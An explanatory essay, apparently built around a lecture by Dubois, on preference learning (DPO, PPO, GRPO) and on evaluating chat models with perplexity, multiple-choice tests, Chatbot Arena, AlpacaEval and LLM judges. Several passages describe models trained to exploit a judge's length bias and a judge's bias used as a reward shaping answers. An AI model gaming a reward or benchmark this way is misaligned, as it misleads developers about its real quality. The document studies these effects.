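Dubois said that DPO and PPO have the same optimum "under some assumptions". *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when those assumptions fail. The two methods reach the same optimum if human choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model can represent the true reward, the language model can represent the best policy (the ideal way of answering), and both methods have unlimited data and perfect optimisation. If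 only the language model is too limited, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO has the advantage.

DPO and methods that train a separate reward model can also perform differently when data is limited. Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which the reward depends on only k out of d features. With n samples, DPO's error shrinks no faster than d/n, while a suitable reward model can achieve an error of roughly k · log d / n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, that is 1,000/n for DPO and 69/n for the reward model, ignoring constants.

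Dubois said that DPO performs as well as PPO in practice. His chart came from AlpacaFarm, where both methods had a win rate of 46.8% according to simulated judges. The paper has no human evaluation of DPO. Two months before the lecture, Ivison and colleagues published a broader comparison using 13-billion-parameter models on five datasets, in which PPO outperformed DPO by an average of 0.7 points.

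| Skill | PPO's average lead over DPO, in points |
|---|---|
| Coding | +2.9 |
| Safety | +2.3 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Instruction following | +0.1 |
| Factuality | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |

The safety figure is due almost entirely to PPO's 12-point lead on one dataset, which consists of votes from the public website Chatbot Arena. The coding lead is more reliable, since PPO was ahead on all five datasets. DPO's average score ranged from 54.7 with the worst dataset to 61.0 with the best, a gap nine times PPO's average lead. This evidence supports Dubois's claim that data matters more than algorithms, but contradicts his claim that the two methods perform identically.

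He also said that PPO's ability to learn from prompts without human labels could help in theory but had brought no gain in practice. Ivison and colleagues found that extra prompts had little effect overall but did help when they closely matched a specific target such as mathematics.

### Who should label the answers

Both methods depend on people's choices, and people often disagree. Dubois showed two short definitions of self-driving cars and said he could not tell at a glance which was better. He expected most people to pick the longer one, and this preference makes models' answers longer as they receive more RLHF. The choice of annotators also affects what a model learns. Dubois also raised the ethics of paying people badly to read toxic text.

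AlpacaFarm measured this disagreement among 16 crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test. One person's choice matched the majority of three others 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. The researchers tried the task themselves after discussing how to do it for about three hours, and Dubois recalled that they reached only 67 or 68%. A pool of 13 simulated annotators, made from OpenAI models with different prompts, matched the human majority 65% of the time and cost $12 per thousand comparisons, compared with $300 for human annotators. The best single GPT-4 prompt reached 68%.

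A model can match the human majority more often than a person does because the two make different kinds of errors. Dubois and colleagues measured variance as how often a single label differs from the majority of other labels from the same source. It was about 0.35 for people and about 0.1 for one GPT-4 prompt. They measured bias as how often the majority of a source's labels differs from the human majority. Bias is zero for people by definition and was about 0.33 for one of the best GPT-4 prompts. Some of this apparent bias must be noise in the human majority, which came from only four votes. Asking more people averages out their variance, but asking GPT-4 the same question again mostly repeats its bias.

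Labels with similar agreement rates can therefore differ in usefulness. Dubois and colleagues trained two models with PPO, one on human labels and the other on GPT-4's. Human judges gave the model trained on human labels a win rate of 55% and the other 50%. The starting model's win rate was 44%, so GPT-4's labels still helped, and they cost a small fraction as much as human labels. Dubois said that using models as labellers had become standard in open-source work.

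### Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

A month after the lecture, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. By the time of his Berkeley lecture, Dubois had added a stage to the pipeline between pretraining and classic post-training, in which the model is trained by reinforcement learning on about a million hard problems with checkable answers. According to sha-huang's notes, this stage took weeks and cost more than $1 million in compute, well above the figures for classic post-training, which used about 100,000 problems. A program can check a mathematical result or run code, so this training doesn't need a model of human preferences.

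In May 2026, Dubois recalled he had once thought reinforcement learning was needlessly complicated. When ChatGPT came out, he believed he could get the same results without it, and Alpaca was an attempt to do so with SFT alone. He now thinks reinforcement learning began to work once models were large enough to start with good knowledge of the world. SFT is still useful beforehand, because a model that never finds a correct answer during reinforcement learning has nothing to learn from.

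He also said that open-source developers had largely converged on GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. GRPO works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, say eight.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.
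4. It adjusts the weights to make every token of the correct answers more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely. As in PPO, it limits the size of the change, often with a penalty for drifting from a reference model.
5. The updated model writes new answers, and the process repeats.

GRPO removes PPO's value network and uses the group's average as the expected score instead. Dubois described GRPO's advantage as the simplicity of sampling many answers and finding the correct ones, though PPO also samples answers. Without that network, the model learns nothing from a problem when all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, so developers need problems of suitable difficulty. Each token in an answer also gets the same credit. Dubois considered this a major difficulty for agents, which may work for a long time before anyone can tell whether they succeeded, leaving it unclear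 which steps helped. Sampling on that scale is also very expensive.

Dubois was asked whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or only brings out existing ones, and he said this was hard to answer scientifically. One could argue that everything is latent in a model pretrained on the whole internet. But Alpaca used about 50,000 examples, while he estimated that the Chinese models Kimi and DeepSeek used closer to a million in reinforcement learning. Models had also clearly gained useful skills, such as checking and correcting their own answers. His 2024 claim that fine-tuning teaches nothing new was about SFT on small datasets and does not extend to this kind of training.

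Despite GRPO's success, the older methods are still in use. Olmo 3, a family of open models that the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2025, goes through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. DPO remains attractive because it can use a fixed set of answers, although *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes this as a significant limitation and reviews variants that collect new answers during training. *OffSeeker* (2026) uses DPO to avoid the cost of online reinforcement learning for research agents. A fine-tuned model attempted each task several times, and a stronger model graded the attempts. Pairing the two best attempts at each task with the two worst produced about 21,000 pairs in total.

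## Evaluation, from perplexity to LLM judges

A developer can test a pretrained model by measuring how well it predicts text it has not seen. Assistants are harder to test, because most requests have many good answers and no answer key. Dubois discussed the two problems separately.

### Perplexity

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. For a text of L tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) · [log p(x1) + log p(x2 | x1) + ... + log p(xL | x1, ..., xL−1)])

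If a model gives every correct token a probability of one tenth, its perplexity is 10. Dubois described perplexity as roughly the number of tokens the model is hesitating between. He said that perplexity on one standard dataset fell from about 70 in 2017 to less than 10 in 2023.

He also told the class that perplexity lies between 1 and the size of the vocabulary. The lower bound is right, since perfect prediction gives 1, but there is no upper bound. A model that guesses uniformly has a perplexity equal to the vocabulary size, such as 50,000 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and a model that gives the correct tokens lower probabilities than that does worse. If it gives each correct token a probability of one in a million, its perplexity is a million.

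Perplexities from different tokenizers are not comparable. Dubois explained this with the supposed bound, but a better reason is that perplexity averages the loss over tokens. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 3,000 on a passage, but one tokenizer splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,500. The average losses are 3 and 2, so the perplexities are 20.1 and 7.4, although both models predict the passage equally well. Academics have mostly stopped comparing models by perplexity, but developers still watch it while training their own models.

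For assistants, Dubois rejected perplexity altogether, because RLHF no longer trains a model to match what people write. In the extreme case, the model would put all its probability on one answer and none on a good paraphrase. When a student objected that the model still predicts the next token, Dubois agreed that the reality is less extreme. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model rules out the extreme case, because the best model under that penalty keeps some probability on every answer the starting model could give. His conclusion still holds, since those probabilities no longer track how often people write something.

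### Multiple-choice tests

Academics turned instead to large collections of tests with known answers. Dubois said the two most common were probably HELM, from Stanford, and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. Both included MMLU, but Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% on HELM's version of the test and 48.8% on the leaderboard's.

Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap mainly to how each program extracts the model's answer. The original MMLU code picks the most probable of the letters A, B, C and D, even if the model gives some other word a higher probability. HELM requires the model to generate the correct letter. The leaderboard's software compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, including both letter and text.

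| Program | What it checks | LLaMA 65B | Falcon 40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MMLU code | Probabilities of the four letters | 63.6% | 55.8% |
| HELM | The letter the model generates | 63.7% | 57.1% |
| Leaderboard, early 2023 | Probabilities of the four full answers | 48.8% | 52.7% |

Which of these two models scores better even depends on the method. Hugging Face then began rescoring its leaderboard with a version that matched the original code. The problem also affected closed models. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) cites a Gemini model for which Google reported 71.8% and outside researchers 65.2%, and criticizes many developers for not publishing enough of their prompts for anyone to repeat the test.

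A high score may also mean that the model was trained on the test. Dubois described a "cute trick" from his supervisor Hashimoto's group for detecting this. Test questions usually appear online in a fixed but arbitrary order. The researcher compares the probability the model assigns to the whole test in its published order with the probability it assigns to shuffled versions. If the published order is clearly more probable, the model was probably trained on that file. The method needs access to the model's probabilities, which companies do not always provide, and it would miss a test whose questions appeared separately in the training data. Dubois thought contamination mattered less to companies, which know what they trained on.

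Neither collection is still central to the field. Hugging Face archived the Open LLM Leaderboard after evaluating more than 11,000 models. HELM is in maintenance mode and, according to CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, its maintainers no longer have time to support research collaborations.

### Chatbot Arena

Dubois considered Chatbot Arena the most trusted benchmark for open-ended answers. A visitor to this public website types any prompt and receives answers from two anonymous models. The visitor votes for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad", and only then learns the models' names. LMSYS, the research organisation that ran the site, turned the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry formula, which here scores each model instead of each answer.

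Dubois warned that people who spend time comparing chatbots tend to be technical, so many of their prompts are about software errors or AI tools. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) argues that votes from these comparisons favour answers that seem helpful and do little to ensure that those answers are factually correct, honest or safe.

Voters' standards also change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that never changed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% overall and, for the same pair, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than newcomers in 2023. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, so the Arena's rankings are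 more stable than its users' satisfaction.

Companies have a strong incentive to do well on the site. In April 2025, the Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference, and changed their rules, according to a software blog (Willison, 2025). Outsiders can also interfere with the rankings. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) cites work in which a few hundred rigged votes, out of 1.7 million, significantly changed the top of the ranking.

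### AlpacaEval and its 98% correlation

The Arena is too slow and expensive for a developer who wants to test a new version every day. Dubois's alternative, AlpacaEval, replaces the voters with a language model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The model under test and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer the same 805 instructions, which represent what people asked Alpaca's public demo. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, sees each pair of answers in random order and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the win rate. According to the project's page on the Python Package Index (PyPI, *AlpacaEval*), an evaluation costs less than $10 and takes less than three minutes.

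Dubois told the class that AlpacaEval had a 98% correlation with Chatbot Arena. The figure is a Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings of the same models. Across 38 models, 0.98 means that a model's places in the two rankings typically differ by about two. The correlation does not measure how often the judge agrees with people on single answers. In AlpacaFarm, the best GPT-4 prompt matched the human majority only 68% of the time, but the judge's errors on single answers can largely cancel out over 805 instructions.

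The 0.98 also applies only to the version that corrects for length. Without the correction, the value was 0.94, which corresponds to a typical difference of about four places. The bootstrap p-value for the improvement was 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the evidence that the correction improved the ranking is suggestive but not strong.

A high rank correlation is easier to reach when the list includes very weak models. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) looked only at 20 leading models and found a correlation of 0.91 for the corrected AlpacaEval. It also scored each benchmark on the pairs of models that the Arena could confidently separate. A benchmark got +1 if it confidently ranked a pair in the same order as the Arena, −1 if it confidently ranked them in the opposite order, and 0 if it couldn't separate them. AlpacaEval averaged 81%. MT-Bench, an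 older test with an LLM judge, had an almost identical rank correlation but averaged only 26%. LMSYS was introducing a rival benchmark, which scored 89%, but its objection to relying on rank correlation alone is sound.

### Why long answers win

AlpacaEval originally did not correct for its language model judge's preference for longer answers, because people had shown a similar preference in the data its developers studied. Dubois said in the lecture that this similarity was misleading, because people like longer answers only up to a point. Someone who asks a simple question and gets five pages will object. A language model may keep rating longer answers higher, and developers who optimise for its ratings will keep making answers longer.

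Dubois and colleagues tested how much this mattered by changing only the prompt. They asked models either to answer "with as much detail as possible" or to be as concise as possible while including everything necessary. GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers were the baseline, so that model was compared with itself.

| GPT-4 Turbo's instructions | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
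| Be concise | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| None | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Be detailed | 64.3% | 51.6% |

Weaker models also gained. Asking Claude 2.1 for detail raised its raw win rate from 15.7% to 24.4%, above the 18.3% that Mixtral, an open model, scored with its ordinary answers.

### The correction

The corrected column comes from a logistic regression, which Dubois mentioned in the lecture but had no time to explain. It predicts the judge's verdict from the sum of three terms:

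P(judge prefers the model) = σ[(θm − θb) + φ · tanh(Δ / s) + (ψm − ψb) · γx]

The function σ, as in DPO, turns any number into a probability. The model term, θm − θb, measures the general difference in quality between the tested model m and the baseline b. In the length term, Δ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model. In the instruction term, γx is the difficulty of instruction x, and ψm − ψb is the effect of that difficulty on this pair of models.

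After fitting the formula to the judge's verdicts, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities over all instructions. The average estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were the same length.

Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline, so that the model and instruction terms are both 0. If φ is 1 and an answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is tanh(1), or 0.76. The judge then prefers that answer with probability σ(0.76), about 68%. If the length term is 0, the probability is σ(0), or 50%.

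Because tanh flattens out, each further increase in length has less effect. In the formula the effect can never reverse, though it would for Dubois's reader faced with five pages. The formula keeps two useful properties of a win rate: the baseline scores 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns a score of 30% into 70%. Dividing the win rate by length would usually lose both.

The correction changed the leaderboard rankings. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, went from 15.8% to 30.2% and rose 20 places. An open model based on Mistral, with answers more than twice as long, went from 34.9% to 30.0% and fell eight places. Open models that had gone through RLHF lost the most. Dubois and colleagues thought this was consistent with those models' developers having exploited the bias.

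### Testing the correction

Developers can still influence the corrected score by changing the length of the model's answers. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to obey word limits. Its length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the limit. Uninformative answers have also scored highly on benchmarks of this kind.

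Optimisation can raise the score in other ways. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) combined several variants of DPO and took a Llama 3 model of the same size from a score of 22.9% to 51.7%, slightly ahead of the GPT-4 Turbo baseline. The training may well have improved the model's answers, but it is unlikely to have made such a small model as good as GPT-4 Turbo in general. More likely, the model learned to give the kind of answers this judge scores highly on simple instructions.

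Removing the effect of length may also be a mistake, because a longer answer may be better because it explains more. LMSYS tested this by prompting GPT-3.5 to be either "chatty" or detailed. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the chatty version used 33 more tokens per answer and gained 0.7 points, while the detailed version used 93 more and gained 6.7. The detailed version gained more than three times as many points per extra token. At least some of what looks like length bias therefore seems to be a preference for content.

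Two weeks after the lecture, LMSYS applied a similar regression to human votes and cited Dubois's paper for the technique. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports a coefficient of 0.249 for length, compared with 0.031 or less for each of three kinds of formatting. After the correction, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th. LMSYS warned that length and quality may be correlated, for example when an answer to a reasoning question includes its steps. In that case the regression removes some of the effect of real quality along with the bias.

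Yuan and colleagues object that many questions have no single right length. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences or several pages, depending on who is asking and on what device. They propose stating a word limit in the prompt and counting any answer that exceeds it as a loss. In their tests, GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit almost half the time.

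### LLM judges in 2025 and 2026

LLM judges have known biases besides length. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tests nine biases, including preferences for an answer's position and for emotional language, and cites evidence that fake references and rich formatting sway both people and models. Judges may also favour their own answers. When LMSYS replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus as the judge, Claude 3 Opus's score rose from 60.4 to 71.8. Self-preference can't fully explain this, because Yi-34B, an unrelated model, gained twice as much. Dubois and colleagues tried three judges on five models and got the same ranking each time.

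Recent evidence on length bias is mixed. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On MT-Bench, the correlation between length difference and verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. However, they used a single set of judging instructions, and a correlation over ordinary answers cannot separate padding from useful detail. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used pairs in which one answer had been expanded or cut short. Gemini and Llama judges favoured length regardless of content, whereas Claude and GPT-4o marked down filler but still rewarded completeness. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), judges that handle images as well as text were more vulnerable to length bias than to position bias. Length bias has shrunk or disappeared in some judges, but a developer would have to test a particular judge to know whether it has.

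Some judges are still biased by the order of the answers. Norman and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that, while the small model Qwen 3 8B was off by 19. Qwen also gave highly consistent answers when asked the same question again, so repeating a test would not have exposed this bias.

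The same study argues that raw agreement with people flatters judges. It recommends Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On MT-Bench, judges that agreed with people about 85% of the time had a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only about 0.48. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because 85% agreement on two equally common verdicts would give a kappa of 0.70. The 85% leaves out pairs that people called ties, and kappa apparently includes them, so much of the gap may come from how the judges handle ties. A judge's rank also depends on the task. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can recognise objectively correct answers.

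One remedy is to keep some human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) compared GPT-4.1 mini's verdicts with Arena votes and found that the raw win rates were inaccurate for all six models. Using human votes on 10% of the pairs to estimate the judge's errors brought the win rates closer to the human ones and improved the ranking.

AlpacaEval has not kept up with new models. The software company Klu's guide, *What is AlpacaEval?*, dates the latest official leaderboard to 27 December 2024 and notes that it covers no frontier model from 2026. Dubois still taught the method at Berkeley in September 2025. The best models are hard to tell apart on newer benchmarks. Lambert writes in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* that when Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026, the differences in their headline scores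 were tiny and did not settle which one to use.

### Judges as teachers

By May 2026, Dubois thought evaluation had become harder because models had improved. In the interview transcribed by The Transcript Desk, he said that an expert can list the errors in advance when the task is finding a bug, but that there are many good ways to build a website. Models were also overtaking most people in some fields, so fewer experts could grade them. He had chosen data and evaluation as his first project at OpenAI because he thought they got too little attention.

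He called model judges "absolutely critical" and said a large part of his team worked on them. Better models make better judges, which can then help train better models. sha-huang's notes on the Berkeley lecture already list an LLM judge among the possible rewards for reinforcement learning, alongside fixed rules and reward models. A judge's bias does more damage as a reward than on a leaderboard, where it misranks finished models, because it shapes every answer the model learns to give. Dubois described this runaway optimisation in 2024.

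The overlap also makes each evaluation useful for less time. Dubois pointed out that anyone who builds an evaluation has, in effect, built a way to generate training data. Even developers who do not target the test itself will train on similar data, and their models soon score too well for the test to be informative.
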